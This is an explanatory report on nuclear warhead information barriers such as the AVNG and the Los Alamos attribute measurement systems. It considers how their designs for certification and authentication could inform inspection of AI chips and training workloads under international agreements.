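# Nuclear warhead information barriers as a model for inspecting AI chips and workloads

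## What an information barrier does and why inspectors need one

An information barrier is a combination of hardware, software and procedures that takes in secret measurements and releases only an agreed, non-secret answer, usually a yes or a no. The United States, Russia, Britain, Norway and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites worldwide, worked on such systems so that foreign inspectors could check a warhead or a piece of weapons plutonium without learning its design. More recently, researchers preparing for possible international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) have proposed similar systems for the data centres where companies train and run AI models. In both fields, the host is the party whose warheads, chips or data are inspected, and the inspector checks the host's claims. Nuclear papers often call the inspector the "monitoring party",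 while AI papers use the computer security terms "prover" for the host and "verifier" for the inspector.

Plutonium gives off gamma rays and neutrons that pass through the walls of a closed container. With good detectors, an inspector can use them to work out how much plutonium is inside and its mix of isotopes (lighter and heavier forms of the element). Inspectors do this routinely with nuclear waste and spent reactor fuel, as MacArthur, Hauck and Thron note in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (2012), and in those cases the two sides can read the instrument together. For a warhead, the same readings are design secrets. More generally, MacArthur writes in *Attribute Verification and Information Barriers* that any useful radiation measurement of a classified object gives a classified result.

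*Information Barriers* (Close, MacArthur and Nicholas, 2001) favors measuring as accurately as possible and then hiding the result. It advises against blurring the measurement until it reveals nothing, because a cruder measurement might lower the risk of a leak but could also produce more false conclusions.

Arms control treaties between the United States and Russia avoided the problem by counting missile silos, submarines and bombers, and assigning an agreed number of warheads to each. A treaty that capped every warhead, including those in storage, would require inspectors to examine individual weapons, as Yan and Glaser point out in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*. According to *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026), no state has yet tried to verify the dismantling of nuclear weapons under an agreement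 with another party, so the experience with warhead barriers comes from prototypes and demonstrations.

The oldest example protected a trade secret, the technology of gas centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium). In the early 1980s, six countries that had these centrifuges needed to let IAEA inspectors check their plants without revealing how the machines worked. Close and colleagues describe the resulting instrument, the Cascade Header Enrichment Monitor, which inspectors used on pipes outside the centrifuge hall. It measured the enrichment of the gas inside, displayed only whether the gas was confirmed as low-enriched uranium or that the pipe was effectively empty, and then erased its data. The term "information barrier" came into use in the late 1990s. *The Functional Requirements and Design Basis for Information Barriers* (Fuller, 2012) reports that a US working group met at Sandia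 National Laboratories in February 1999 to set functional requirements for the warhead version.

### From the container to the light

*Authentication of Monitoring Systems for Non-Proliferation and Arms Control* (Kouzes and Fuller, 2001) describes a generic system. The item sits in a closed container near the detectors. A high-purity germanium detector records the energies of the item's gamma rays. Each isotope emits gamma rays at characteristic energies, so the spectrum shows whether plutonium is present and in what isotopic ratio. Neutron counters provide a separate signal, and the more elaborate counters, combined with the gamma-ray result, give the mass of the plutonium. Computers inside the barrier convert both signals into numbers that are as secret as the weapon.

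The next component compares each number with a non-secret threshold that both parties have agreed on. Only the yes-or-no result of each comparison goes on to the data barrier, which passes information only from inside to outside. *Information Barriers and Authentication* (MacArthur and Wolford, 2001) describes the display at the far end as a row of indicator lights, green where the item agrees with the threshold and red where it does not.

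Shielded cabinets around this chain stop radio emissions from carrying data out and make it harder to send a signal in. A module called the security watchdog supplies power to everything else. If someone opens the system while a secret item is present, the watchdog cuts the power, which erases the measurements because they are stored only in memory that needs power to hold data. The equipment has two modes. In open mode, the parties measure non-secret radioactive sources with monitors attached and study every number. In secure mode, they disconnect the monitors, close the cabinet and see only the lights. They can repeat the open-mode measurements in secure mode to check that the lights agree with the earlier results.

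MacArthur (2000), in *Information Barriers*, describes the barrier as a set of nested shells rather than a single cabinet. Each shell is only moderately strong, and some are electronic while others are procedural, but they are arranged so that no single failure releases a secret. Both sides can examine the design, since only the data are secret. MacArthur also advises keeping as little secret data as possible inside the barrier, because the safest data are those the system never acquires. This conflicts slightly with the advice to measure as accurately as possible, but a designer can follow both by measuring few things accurately.

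### Attributes and templates

The computer can check the measurement against an attribute, which is a property with an agreed threshold, such as "more than 2 kilograms of plutonium", and report only pass or fail. Johnson (2000), in *Attributes and Thresholds in Measurements for Transparency Initiatives*, compares this approach to identifying a duck by how it looks, walks and quacks. No single attribute proves that an object came from a weapon, since other pieces of plutonium share some of the same properties, so a system usually tests several together. The Trilateral Initiative, for example, chose a set of attributes for plutonium.

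Johnson sets four conditions for a usable attribute. It must help to separate the items an agreement covers from those it excludes. Instruments must be able to measure it in a reasonable time. Negotiators must be able to discuss it, which they cannot do if its existence is secret. And the measurement must be narrow enough to limit the information that could leak. The attribute also needs a threshold. One that rejects fewer genuine items will in general accept more false ones, and Johnson leaves negotiators to settle that tradeoff case by case.

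A template is a stored radiation measurement of a reference item, which the system compares with measurements of later items. The parties need not agree on any value for mass or isotopes, but they need a reference item that both believe to be genuine and a secure place to keep the secret measurement between visits. Yan and Glaser suggest that the inspector could choose the reference warhead at random from those on deployed missiles, where a fake would be of little use to the host. They report a broad consensus that templates suit a regime with many items of one type and are harder to cheat than attributes. Attributes suit a mixed collection of items with features in common. An attribute system requires no stored secrets, and the parties can test the equipment on non-secret material, but it cannot identify which type of weapon is in the container.

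### Certification and authentication

Both approaches need equipment that the host and the inspector trust for opposite reasons. Certification is how the host becomes confident that the equipment is safe and leaks no secrets. Authentication is how the inspector becomes confident that it reports truthfully and that nobody has altered it. MacArthur and Wolford observe that either is easy alone. If neither side had to accommodate the other, the host could protect its secrets by refusing access, and the inspector could check the result by asking to see the detector signals.

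Certification covers more than the display. *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers* (Tolk, 2007) lists tests for radio, acoustic and cable emissions, and for side channels, the unintended paths by which information escapes. Timing is one side channel. If the system stops counting once it has enough data, a short wait before the green light suggests a stronger source in the container.

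The barrier itself makes authentication harder. As MacArthur and colleagues remark, it protects the host's secrets but also hides from the inspector nearly everything that could confirm the host's declaration. From outside the cabinet, a working instrument looks the same as a green bulb wired to a battery. The host will probably also supply the equipment and operate it in its own building. Kouzes and Fuller are most concerned about a "hidden switch", a covert feature that lets the equipment behave correctly during tests and give false results in use, so ordinary testing will not find it. The inspector has to examine the circuits and source code and then show that the installed program is the one examined, which is much harder with modern electronics.

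The inspector and the host each want to be the last to examine the equipment in private, because either could tamper with it if left alone. The inspector could add a hidden transmitter, and the host could add a hidden switch. In practice the host gets the final private look. The inspector also cannot take the equipment away for dismantling once it has measured a secret item.

As a remedy, MacArthur and colleagues propose designing the system jointly and building several identical copies. The host certifies all of them. The inspector then picks one at random for the measurement and at least one more to take home and disassemble. A host that wants to cheat has to decide which copies to rig before knowing which will be used for the measurement and which will be taken apart.

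Suppose that the host makes ten copies, that the inspector randomly selects one to use and another to take home, and that the inspector's laboratory always detects a rigged copy. The host's best strategy is to rig five. The chance that the inspector uses a rigged copy and takes home a clean one is then 5/10 × 5/9, or about 28 per cent. If the inspector takes home three copies, the host's best chance of escaping detection drops to about 13 per cent. These odds might deter a state that has much to lose from exposure, but they fall far short of proof, and each further copy costs money. MacArthur and colleagues concede that the practicalities of random selection "are not well understood".

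They also notice an imbalance. The host demands total confidence that nothing leaks, while authentication is usually defined as giving the inspector only "appropriate" confidence. This is partly offset because most agreements are reciprocal, so each host also acts as an inspector, and because either side can veto a design it does not trust.

### The same question about AI

An AI chip is a processor built to carry out AI computations efficiently, such as Nvidia's H100. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a chip mounted on a circuit board with its memory, a server holding several boards, and a cluster of many linked servers. A data centre is a building that houses one or more clusters. A workload is a computation run on these chips, and the two most important kinds are training and inference. Training produces a model by adjusting an enormous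 set of numbers, the model weights, until the model does well on its training data. Inference runs the finished model, for instance to answer a customer's question. The paper covers only activity that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months, partly because inspecting anything smaller would mean intruding on consumer hardware.

The host has much to keep secret. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it. The code contains the methods that made the model good, the training data may be private or expensive, and the inference records contain text that customers typed in confidence. Yet an agreement might limit the computation used to train any model, or require each new model to pass tests for help with weapons of mass destruction before its wide release. To check such a rule, the inspector has to establish which model, data and code the host used,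 all of which the host wants to keep secret. Warhead inspectors face the same dilemma, but *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that inspectors at an AI data centre would find no physical trace distinguishing permitted computations from prohibited ones.

Some AI proposals resemble the nuclear design without using its vocabulary. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes what is in effect an attribute check, in which a developer demonstrates that a training run met a set of requirements without revealing the run's technical parameters or exact test results. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) require that the host cannot hide significant amounts of information in the traffic their monitoring device records, and that the inspector cannot extract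 the host's proprietary information from it. Authentication and certification address the same concerns in warhead inspections. An article in Lawfare describes one party running agreed code on its private data while the other sees only the result, and contrasts this with human inspectors, who can remember what they see of a nuclear weapon. This overstates the difference, because warhead information barriers exist to keep inspectors from seeing what the host needs to protect.

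The size of a barrier's output matters for both warheads and AI, but in different ways. A single number, such as the mass of plutonium, can be a weapon secret. Baker and colleagues note that a yes or no is one bit, whereas large model weights or full datasets may take terabytes. An AI barrier that released a few kilobytes would not give away the weights, but it could still leak an algorithm or some of the training or customer data. Baker and colleagues therefore also make a yes or no the minimal output, and would release more only when the parties need clarity badly enough to accept the risk.

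If a system of this kind reported only "this cluster complies," the report would combine three claims, based on how Baker and colleagues divide up verification: the declared workloads ran as the host described them, they satisfied the rules, and the cluster ran no other large workload. An agreement would also need evidence that the host has no undeclared large cluster. A barrier around a known cluster cannot provide that evidence, just as a green light over one container cannot rule out a warhead in another building.

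## The Trilateral Initiative's plutonium measurement system

The United States, Russia and the IAEA began their joint work on weapons plutonium on 17 September 1996, when the US energy secretary, the Russian atomic energy minister and the IAEA's director general met in Vienna to discuss how the agency could verify plutonium and uranium from weapons (IAEA, *Trilateral Statement to the Press*, 1996). Both states were declaring some of this material surplus to their defence needs. The Trilateral Initiative followed, seeking legal, technical and financial arrangements that would let the IAEA confirm that the surplus stayed out of weapons, even while the material still had secret characteristics.

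A working group from the three parties, which normally met five times a year, drafted a model agreement. Mayhew's *Verification Is Possible* explains that this draft was stricter than the voluntary agreements that nuclear-armed states already had with the IAEA. A state that submitted plutonium could not simply take it back. The agency would monitor the plutonium indefinitely, or until the state had consumed it or diluted it too much for further nuclear use. The group set no target for how much material the scheme should cover.

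The host states wanted to keep their weapon designs secret, and they were also legally required to. Article I of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the recognised nuclear powers to help other states acquire nuclear weapons, even indirectly, and the IAEA draws its inspectors from many countries. A host would therefore have needed an information barrier even if it had been willing to trust the inspectors with its designs.

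The technical experts settled on three attributes, which Langner, Hsue and colleagues (2001) list in *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*. The container must hold plutonium, the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 must be below 0.1, and the mass of plutonium must exceed an agreed threshold. A low ratio suggests production for weapons, because weapon designers want plutonium-239, and plutonium-240 builds up the longer fuel stays in a reactor. As of 2001, the experts had not set the mass threshold, which they expected to vary with the stock under inspection. They never developed a method for uranium.

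The Initiative only had to establish that a container held a worthwhile amount of weapons-grade plutonium; it did not have to identify a warhead. The experts specified an instrument to do this, called the AVNG, an attribute verification system based on neutrons and gamma rays.

### How two kinds of radiation give a mass

The gamma-ray spectrum shows whether plutonium is present. The AVNG calculates the isotopic ratio from a narrow band of the spectrum at energies near 640 keV (thousand electronvolts), according to Razinkov, Kondratov and colleagues in *The Design and Implementation of the AVNG Measurement System*. Plutonium-240 emits gamma rays at about 642 keV and plutonium-239 at about 646 keV. Because these energies are so close, the container absorbs both almost equally and the detector registers both almost equally well, so these effects nearly cancel in the ratio. The software divides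 the strength of each signal by the known rate at which a gram of that isotope produces it, then takes the ratio of the two results. This ratio would be the same for ten grams as for ten kilograms, so the system also needs neutron measurements to determine the mass.

Some plutonium-240 nuclei split spontaneously, often releasing several neutrons almost at once. *Application Guide to Neutron Multiplicity Counting* (Ensslin, Harker and colleagues, 1998) lists the probability of a fission releasing no neutrons as about 0.066, one as 0.232 and two as 0.329, and a fission can release six or more. A simple neutron count would be misleading because plutonium also emits alpha particles, which knock single neutrons out of light elements such as oxygen. Neutrons from one fission can also cause further fissions before they leave the item, which multiplies the signal.

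A neutron multiplicity counter separates these effects by recording how many neutrons arrive together. From the rates of single neutrons, pairs and triples, the software calculates the amount of spontaneous fission, the multiplication inside the item and the share of neutrons that come from alpha particles. *Progress of the AVNG System* (Budnikov, Bulatov and colleagues, 2005) describes a counter with 164 tubes of helium-3 gas arranged in three rings around the container, and gives a calculated detection efficiency of about 30 per cent. At that efficiency, the counter detects both neutrons in a pair about 9 per cent of the time and all three in a triple less than 3 per cent of the time.

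The amount of spontaneous fission does not translate directly into grams of plutonium-240, because plutonium-238 and plutonium-242 also split spontaneously. Physicists therefore express the result as an effective mass, the mass of pure plutonium-240 that would produce the same rate of pairs. The standard formula, with each m standing for the mass of one isotope, is:

m(240-effective) = 2.52 × m(238) + m(240) + 1.68 × m(242)

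Applying the same weights to the percentage of each isotope gives the effective fraction of the plutonium. The last step, which appears in the test method of the standards body ASTM, uses the isotopic data to convert the effective mass into the total mass of plutonium, in practice by dividing the effective mass by the effective fraction.

If the neutron counter gives an effective mass of 30 grams and the effective fraction is 5.7 per cent, the container holds 30/0.057, or about 526 grams of plutonium. The mass light would turn green with an illustrative threshold of 500 grams, but red with the 2-kilogram threshold that the AVNG's builders later chose. The inspector does not see the effective mass, the effective fraction or the total mass in either case.

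The four plutonium sources made for testing the AVNG show why both measurements are necessary. *Reference Material Manufacture and Certification for the AVNG*, by Livke, Hauck and colleagues, lists the certified composition of each source. Applying the formula to these compositions gives the effective masses below.

| Plutonium mass | Ratio of Pu-240 to Pu-239 | Effective mass | Ratio light (below 0.1) | Mass light (above 2 kg) |
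|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.994 kg | 0.072 | 96 g | green | red |
| 3.477 kg | 0.072 | 336 g | green | green |
| 0.999 kg | 0.254 | 291 g | red | red |
| 2.006 kg | 0.107 | 400 g | red | green |

The second source contains three and a half times as much plutonium as the third, but their effective masses differ by only about 15 per cent, so they would look similar if only neutrons were measured. The calculation must also account for the minor isotopes plutonium-238 and plutonium-242. Ignoring them would put the 3.477-kilogram source at about 5.1 kilograms. The error is this large because the plutonium in the test sources came from the spent fuel of power reactors. It would be much smaller for weapons plutonium, which contains very little of either isotope.

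### From the Los Alamos prototype to the AVNG

American experts built a first prototype and showed it at an Initiative workshop at Los Alamos National Laboratory in June 1999. They combined several technical solutions in one machine to stimulate discussion. *Review of Prior U.S. Attribute Measurement Systems* (White, 2012) describes the neutron computer as a Windows desktop running the IAEA's standard analysis program. The gamma computer was a small circuit board that ran MS-DOS from a disc image about the size of a floppy disk. The prototype already had layered shielding, memory that lost its contents without power, and pairs of red and green lights. But it was a demonstration model. The United States had not certified it for use on secret items, and no inspector had authenticated it.

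The system measured gamma rays first and then neutrons, so it had to hold the secret isotopic result in memory until the neutron count was complete. The specification that followed called for taking both measurements at once, to shorten the time the result spent in memory. It also called for computers without hard drives, programs with no unnecessary functions, and simple switches as the operator's only input.

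Maintenance was a less expected problem. The 1999 prototype and a six-attribute system shown the following year both developed intermittent faults that occurred only in secure mode. Langner and colleagues report that engineers spent a lot of time looking for the causes, because secure mode hid the diagnostic data along with the secrets. Ordinary IAEA instruments have interactive screens that help inspectors diagnose faults, but in an information barrier such a screen is another channel through which secrets could leak. The proposed remedy was a private display of error codes for the host, connected through a one-way data barrier so that the host could read the codes but not interfere with the measurement.

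Construction of the AVNG moved to VNIIEF, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory in the closed city of Sarov. The United States paid for the work, under a contract dated 30 November 2001, according to Razinkov, Kondratov and colleagues in *AVNG System Objectives and Concept*. Earlier American systems had put the equipment in shielded boxes, whereas VNIIEF built what was essentially a shielded room and relied more on software to control access to information, as Smith and MacArthur (2019) note in *AVNG*. The room was roughly 3.7 metres by 2.6 metres, and 2.2 metres high. It had one compartment for the detectors and another for the electronics, which had a second layer of shielding. It also had infrared sensors to detect intruders. Fibre-optic cables connected the equipment to the operator's panel outside, which had three pairs of lamps.

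The AVNG's most important safeguard for the inspector was its division into two computers. The measurement computer ran the detectors, analysed the data and compared the results with the thresholds. The control computer handled the doors, the alarms, the operator's panel and the sensors that showed whether the item was secret. Thron, MacArthur and colleagues explain in *AVNG Authentication Features* that information could travel from the measurement computer to the control computer but not back. The measurement program therefore received no signal from the control computer that distinguished a test from a real inspection, and so had no basis for behaving differently. This addresses the hidden switch that worried Kouzes and Fuller, but only if the inspector can confirm that the link is one-way and that the item itself does not reveal whether the measurement is a test.

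The link between the two computers also protected the host. In the 2005 design, a relay physically disconnected the computers during a measurement. After its comparison, the measurement computer deleted the data, closed the relay to restore the connection, and passed on the result. The system also wiped its working memory at the end of each operating mode and after any unexpected event.

*The Effects of Information Barrier Requirements on the Trilateral Initiative* (MacArthur, Langner and colleagues, 2001) sorts the parts of such a system by whose interests they serve. The output barrier, between the computers and the lights, mainly protects the host. The input barrier, between the start buttons and the computers, mainly protects the inspector, because the host will press those buttons and could otherwise use them to send the analysis program a covert instruction. The paper also suggests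 putting the computers in smaller enclosures inside the host's shielded cabinet and sealing those enclosures with the inspector's seals. It treats the analysis software as a particular concern, since a few lines of unwanted code are easy to hide in a large program.

VNIIEF kept the AVNG's software comparatively simple. It ran on eCos, a small open-source operating system, and each routine had a single clear function. The analysis programs were adapted from two American codes. The engineers first tried to build the control electronics from individual components, but more than a hundred signal lines made the result unreliable. They switched to commercial plug-in modules, which also made it easy for an inspector to work out what each one was for. Russian authorities certified the finished system for use at the Sarov facility, a step the 1999 prototype never reached.

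### Calibrating with material that is not secret

Inspectors normally test an instrument on samples from the stock they are inspecting. They could not do this under the Trilateral Initiative because the stock was secret. Langner and colleagues therefore required a method that the parties could calibrate and authenticate with unclassified material, even if that material was quite unlike the items being inspected.

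The Mayak plant in Russia extracted the plutonium for the four sources from eight spent fuel assemblies and made it into oxide powder. A Russian institute measured ten samples of each of the three mixtures. Separate acceptance tests measured the sources' gamma rays and neutrons and, for two of them, heat. American experts received the test data and confirmed that the analysis agreed with the certificates. Russian staff then sealed the sources in storage containers, and the participants checked the seals again at Sarov.

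The containers also determined whether the system could run in open mode, which displayed its data, or only in secure mode. Containers for test sources had two grooves cut around the outside, and the system could not enter open mode unless optical sensors in the neutron counter detected them. Razinkov and colleagues add that the grooves were immediately visible and that ordinary wear could not produce similar marks. The control computer required every session to start with a calibration and then a background measurement.

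Success with these sources is encouraging but indirect evidence that the system works on weapon components. In plutonium oxide, alpha particles striking oxygen produce many extra neutrons. The dense metal used in weapons produces few of these, but it has more multiplication, in which neutrons cause fissions that release more neutrons. Multiplicity counting accounts for both effects, but the inspector has to trust the calculation in a range where they have seen no results. Langner and colleagues recommended more computer simulation to address this. They also described an electronic device that imitates a detector's pulses, which an inspector could use to test the system without relying on material supplied by the host.

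### Three days at Sarov

In the June 2009 demonstration, the AVNG and the plutonium were in a secure area, and the American observers were in a conference room in an open part of the site. Each morning, Russian operators made measurements while a video camera ran continuously and the observers followed by telephone. In the afternoon, the observers watched the recording with Russian experts, who answered questions.

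This arrangement required the observers to authenticate the video as well as the instrument. *AVNG System Demonstration*, by Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, describes how they did it. Every morning the observers handed over an unpredictable object, such as an airline baggage tag, and later looked for it in the video. They telephoned requests to "smile and wave at the camera" and noted the time. They also chose which plutonium source the operators would measure next. The operators printed the detailed results of open-mode measurements so that the observers could compare them with the video.

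Over the three days the operators made seven measurements. Six used three of the plutonium sources, and one used a decoy called the imitator, which contained californium to emit neutrons and europium to emit gamma rays of the wrong energies. The lights were correct each time, and in open mode the detailed data agreed with the known properties of the item. The only measurement in secure mode used the source with 0.999 kilograms of plutonium and a ratio of 0.254. The operators filled in its groove so that the sensors would treat it as secret, removed the external monitor, closed the doors and armed the alarms. They had just measured the same source in open mode, so the observers could compare the two results.

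The operators then provoked a series of faults by opening the door to the electronics while the system was in secure mode, opening the neutron counter during a measurement, pressing the emergency stop and cutting the power at the circuit breaker. Kondratov and colleagues report that the computers carried out a controlled shutdown and switched off the system, as designed. At the observers' request, the operators also tried to calibrate the system with an empty container, and the calibration failed, as it should have.

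These results show that the design worked on clear cases. The measured sources were all well away from the thresholds, with masses of about 1 or 3.5 kilograms against a limit of 2. The fourth source, at 2.006 kilograms and a ratio of 0.107, would have been a much harder test, but the account of the demonstration lists no measurement of it. *Testing the AVNG* covers earlier trials in which the builders checked the thresholds in both modes. Seven correct answers are too few to estimate how often the system would pass a false item or reject a genuine one, and none of them came from measuring a secret item.

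There is even less evidence on the inspector's main fear, that the host has rigged the equipment. The imitator stood in for a crude fake in the container, but none of the tests simulated rigged equipment. The modular electronics would have suited random selection of parts for inspection, but Thron and colleagues' list of authentication features includes random selection only of the items measured. They expect such features to build confidence in layers but never to make it absolute. MacArthur, Langner and colleagues concede in *The Attribute Measurement Technique* that red and green lights give an inspector more confidence than a closed box would, "but not a great deal more". Most of the observers' confidence came from having helped to write the specification, followed the project for years and recognised the components on the screen.

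### What joint design required

*AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design* (Luke, 2010) examines how experts from two potentially hostile states designed one instrument together. The two sides' aims differed from the start, because a host cares more about protecting its secrets than about proving its declaration.

Luke attributes much of the success to a narrow task. The parties had already agreed on one material, three attributes and a barrier around all three, so Russia did not have to analyse which measurements would expose secrets. It would have excluded the Americans from that discussion. Technical staff also needed to communicate freely. They met in person twice a year in the early years, and they also held monthly conference calls and exchanged messages, on topics from statistics to engineering details. Luke still thinks they should have communicated more. A little trust was necessary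 too, though it could be as simple as a shared wish to see the system finished.

Experts from the three parties had been working together since December 1997. The contract was signed almost two and a half years after the first prototype, and the demonstration took place another seven and a half years later.

Luke calls this timeframe "much too long". Staff left and their replacements had to catch up, and budgets and policy decisions caused delays that the experts could not control. In 2005, for example, Budnikov and colleagues reported that most of the main units were ready but that VNIIEF was still waiting for Los Alamos to export the measuring equipment. AI hardware changes much faster than plutonium. If work on a barrier for Nvidia's H100 chip had begun when the chip was announced in March 2022, and took as long as the AVNG did from contract to first demonstration, the barrier would first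 be demonstrated in late 2029.

### Why the Initiative stopped

The Trilateral Initiative had ended almost seven years before the demonstration. On 16 September 2002 the American and Russian ministers and the head of the IAEA declared that the working group's task "has been fulfilled", in a joint statement that the Acronym Institute reproduces. They promised further three-way discussions, which never took place. According to Mayhew, this was because political support in Washington and Moscow ran out before the technical and legal arrangements were complete. The parties were not obliged to continue, because they had made no binding commitment to submit any material.

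The parties had still not settled three practical questions. The first was how to authenticate the equipment. If the IAEA supplied it, the host would examine it by undisclosed methods and might not return it or explain a rejection, so the group favoured designing, building and testing it jointly. The parties also had no official cost estimate, though an unofficial one was $10 million a year. Finally, they disagreed about when material counted as irreversibly removed from weapons use. Mayhew thinks more time would probably have resolved all three.

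American and Russian laboratories designed the AVNG for the IAEA to use in inspections, but finished it without the agency. The IAEA would have had to authenticate the system for itself before using it. The plan in 2001 was to develop an instrument for Russia's fissile material storage facility, but the Initiative never got as far as inspections.

Mayhew argues that technical work should continue even when politics is unfavourable, so that a method is ready when governments want an agreement. Luke supports each state doing its own preparatory work, but dismisses general research on "advanced information barriers" as a waste of resources, because a sound design depends on what is measured under a particular agreement and how those measurements could leak. Designers of AI barriers face this choice now, since no agreement specifies what they should measure.

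No information barrier is known to have entered routine use on warheads or secret plutonium under an agreement in force. A possible exception is the Plutonium Production Reactor Agreement between the United States and Russia, which Close and colleagues list among the projects that applied the concept. MacArthur mentions a demonstration in November 2000, but it took place at a workshop on the agreement, not during an inspection. The IAEA's centrifuge monitor was used in real plants, where it protected commercial technology. The prospects for a warhead version have since worsened. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) reports that the last treaty limiting the American and Russian nuclear arsenals has lapsed without a successor.

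## The Los Alamos demonstration of 2000 and its successors

At the Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration (FMTTD), held at Los Alamos on 14–17 August 2000, an American team measured part of a real nuclear weapon in front of a Russian delegation. This was almost nine years before the AVNG's demonstration at Sarov. The United States was supporting construction of a storage facility at Mayak for up to 34 tons of Russian weapon-grade plutonium, and Congress wanted assurance that the plutonium came from dismantled weapons. But Russia treated the plutonium's mass and isotopic composition as secret. *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration (FMTTD)* (2001) reports that the delegation watched the measurement on 16 August and that the item was a pit, the core of a nuclear weapon.

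According to White, the team wanted to show the Russians that an attribute system could examine secret components without revealing secrets, and to convince them that an inspector could fully authenticate such a system.

The system tested six attributes, three more than the AVNG:

| Attribute | Threshold | Detector |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium present | Characteristic gamma rays clearly above background | Medium germanium detector |
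| Isotopic ratio | Pu-240 to Pu-239 below 0.1 | Medium germanium detector |
| Mass | More than 500 g | Neutron counter, with the isotopic ratio |
| Age | 1 January 1997, dividing old plutonium from new | Medium germanium detector |
| Not an oxide | Counts as oxide only if gamma rays and neutrons both indicate it | Large germanium detector and neutron counter |
| Symmetry | No segment of the counter more than 15% from the average | Neutron counter |

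The Russians learned nothing new from a green light on the mass threshold, because the United States had already declassified the fact that every American pit containing plutonium has at least 500 grams of it. But the test was weak, because a lump of civilian plutonium could pass it just as easily.

### One measurement, from detector to light

The design plan, *Proposed Attribute Measurement System (AMS) with Information Barrier For the Mayak/PPIA Demonstration* (MacArthur, 1999), places the three detectors around a single measuring position. A handler inserts the container and presses a start button, and the detectors send their signals to four small computers, called analysers, inside a shielded cabinet.

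One analyser uses the medium germanium detector's data to check for plutonium, work out its isotopic ratio and estimate its age. Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241, so the amount of americium shows how long ago chemists last purified the plutonium. Another analyser checks the large germanium detector's data for signs of oxygen. The other two use the neutron counter. One calculates the quantities needed for the mass and checks for the extra neutrons that an oxide produces, while the other compares the counter's eight segments. If the segments averaged 1,000 counts, for example, a segment at 1,160 would turn the symmetry light red.

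The analysers send their results to a fifth computer, the computational block, and are not otherwise connected to one another. The computational block calculates a mass from the neutron and gamma-ray results, compares each value with a threshold stored in read-only memory, and outputs a yes or no for each attribute.

One larger computer could have done all this, but Landry, Gratton and MacArthur favour several small ones in *Multiple Processors vs. A Single Processor In Attribute Measurement Systems* (2002), because each can run a short program on a simple operating system and no single machine needs to hold all the secret data. Identical boards also let the inspector pick spares at random, so a host that rigs a board cannot be sure which job it will do. The drawback is that the links between the computers need protection too.

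The answers leave the cabinet through the data barrier. Each attribute signal passes through a flip-flop, a circuit that holds one bit until it receives a timing pulse, so each light can change only once per measurement. Six such lights can show at most 64 patterns, whereas lights free to flicker could transmit much more. Optical fibres then carry the signals to the display and cannot carry anything back.

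MacArthur wanted the timing pulse to come from the security watchdog, but in the demonstration system it came from the computational block. A computer that handled secret numbers therefore also controlled how often the lights could change.

The display had eight red and eight green lights. Six pairs showed the attribute results, and another pair showed whether the system was open or secure. One of the last two lights signalled a completed measurement, and the other a hardware fault. White says that measuring all six attributes took about an hour.

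### The security watchdog

*Proposed Attribute Measurement System (AMS) with Information Barrier* (MacArthur, Dransfield and colleagues, 1999) describes a watchdog that controlled the system's power with electrical relays and used no software or silicon chips. In secure mode, with the doors closed, the main relay supplied power whether or not the item was secret. Opening a door cut the power at once, which wiped the measurements from the computers' volatile memory. Before opening a door, the operators could restart the computers to overwrite the memory as an extra precaution.

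About 20 seconds after a door opened, a second relay could restore power for open mode, but only if the detector held a specially modified container, which pressed just one of two switches. The power stayed off if an ordinary container pressed both switches or if the detector was empty and neither was pressed.

The October 1999 plan restored power whenever no secret container was pressing the switch, so an empty detector counted as safe. The revised design of February 2000 restored power only with positive evidence that the item was not secret. It was also wired so that a loose cable or broken relay coil would leave the system off.

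The watchdog's only connection to the computers was the power supply, so the computers received no signal showing whether the doors were open or the item was secret. This separation served the same purpose as the AVNG's one-way link. The physical protection was less complete, because the neutron counter had no switch to detect someone opening it. The hosts had to rely on rules that kept people away from the counter and its cables.

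### What the Russians saw and what they could not check

The team first measured two non-secret samples in open mode: an asymmetric array of plutonium metal plates, rich in plutonium-240, and 1.5 kilograms of plutonium oxide. It then switched to secure mode and measured the pit. Next, the Russians chose one of the earlier samples, the oxide, to be measured again, this time in secure mode. After seeing the watchdog shut down the system, the Russians could examine the equipment up close and question the experts.

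The demonstration met its first aim. The United States certified the system for use at its own facility, and the Russians saw it confirm the pit's declared characteristics without receiving secret data. This went further than the Sarov demonstration, which used no secret items. But the Americans had built the equipment and measured their own pit in their own laboratory. At Mayak, Russia would have had to be convinced that such a system was safe, and the Americans would have had to trust the system's results.

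The second aim got no further than preparation. White describes the system as extensively documented "as if" Russia were going to authenticate it. Williams, Frame and colleagues are more critical in *Advances in Information Barrier Design* (2005), writing that the FMTTD included "only superficial attempts" to give an inspector confidence and that its designers gave no real thought to reuse or reliability.

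In *Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration Attribute Measurement System with Information Barrier*, Whiteson and MacArthur (1999) wanted inspectors to test the system with items whose contents the host did not know, but recognised that this might be impossible because the host controls and tracks all the plutonium. They suggested that inspectors instead check the host's reference samples with their own instruments. In *Designing Minimum Functionality Attribute Measurement Hardware*, Karpius and Williams (2009) point out that even then, a rigged system could measure the samples correctly and give false answers only when it detected an isotope that none of them contained.

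### Commercial parts and blind purchases

Between 2005 and 2008, Los Alamos built the Next Generation Attribute Measurement System (NG-AMS), which tested isotopic ratio, mass and age. The lab wanted to find out how far commercial products could replace custom equipment.

*Use of Commercially Available Software in an Attribute Measurement System* (MacArthur, Bracken and colleagues, 2005) argues for using commercial software. Earlier custom programs had been prone to crashes, and making them as reliable as commercial ones could take millions of dollars and many years. Their programmers might also retire. Commercial products already had manuals, support and thousands of users who would probably have noticed hidden functions. The parties could also make "blind buys", buying through an intermediary so that the seller did not know who the real customer was. They could then install one sealed copy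 of Windows and keep others for examination.

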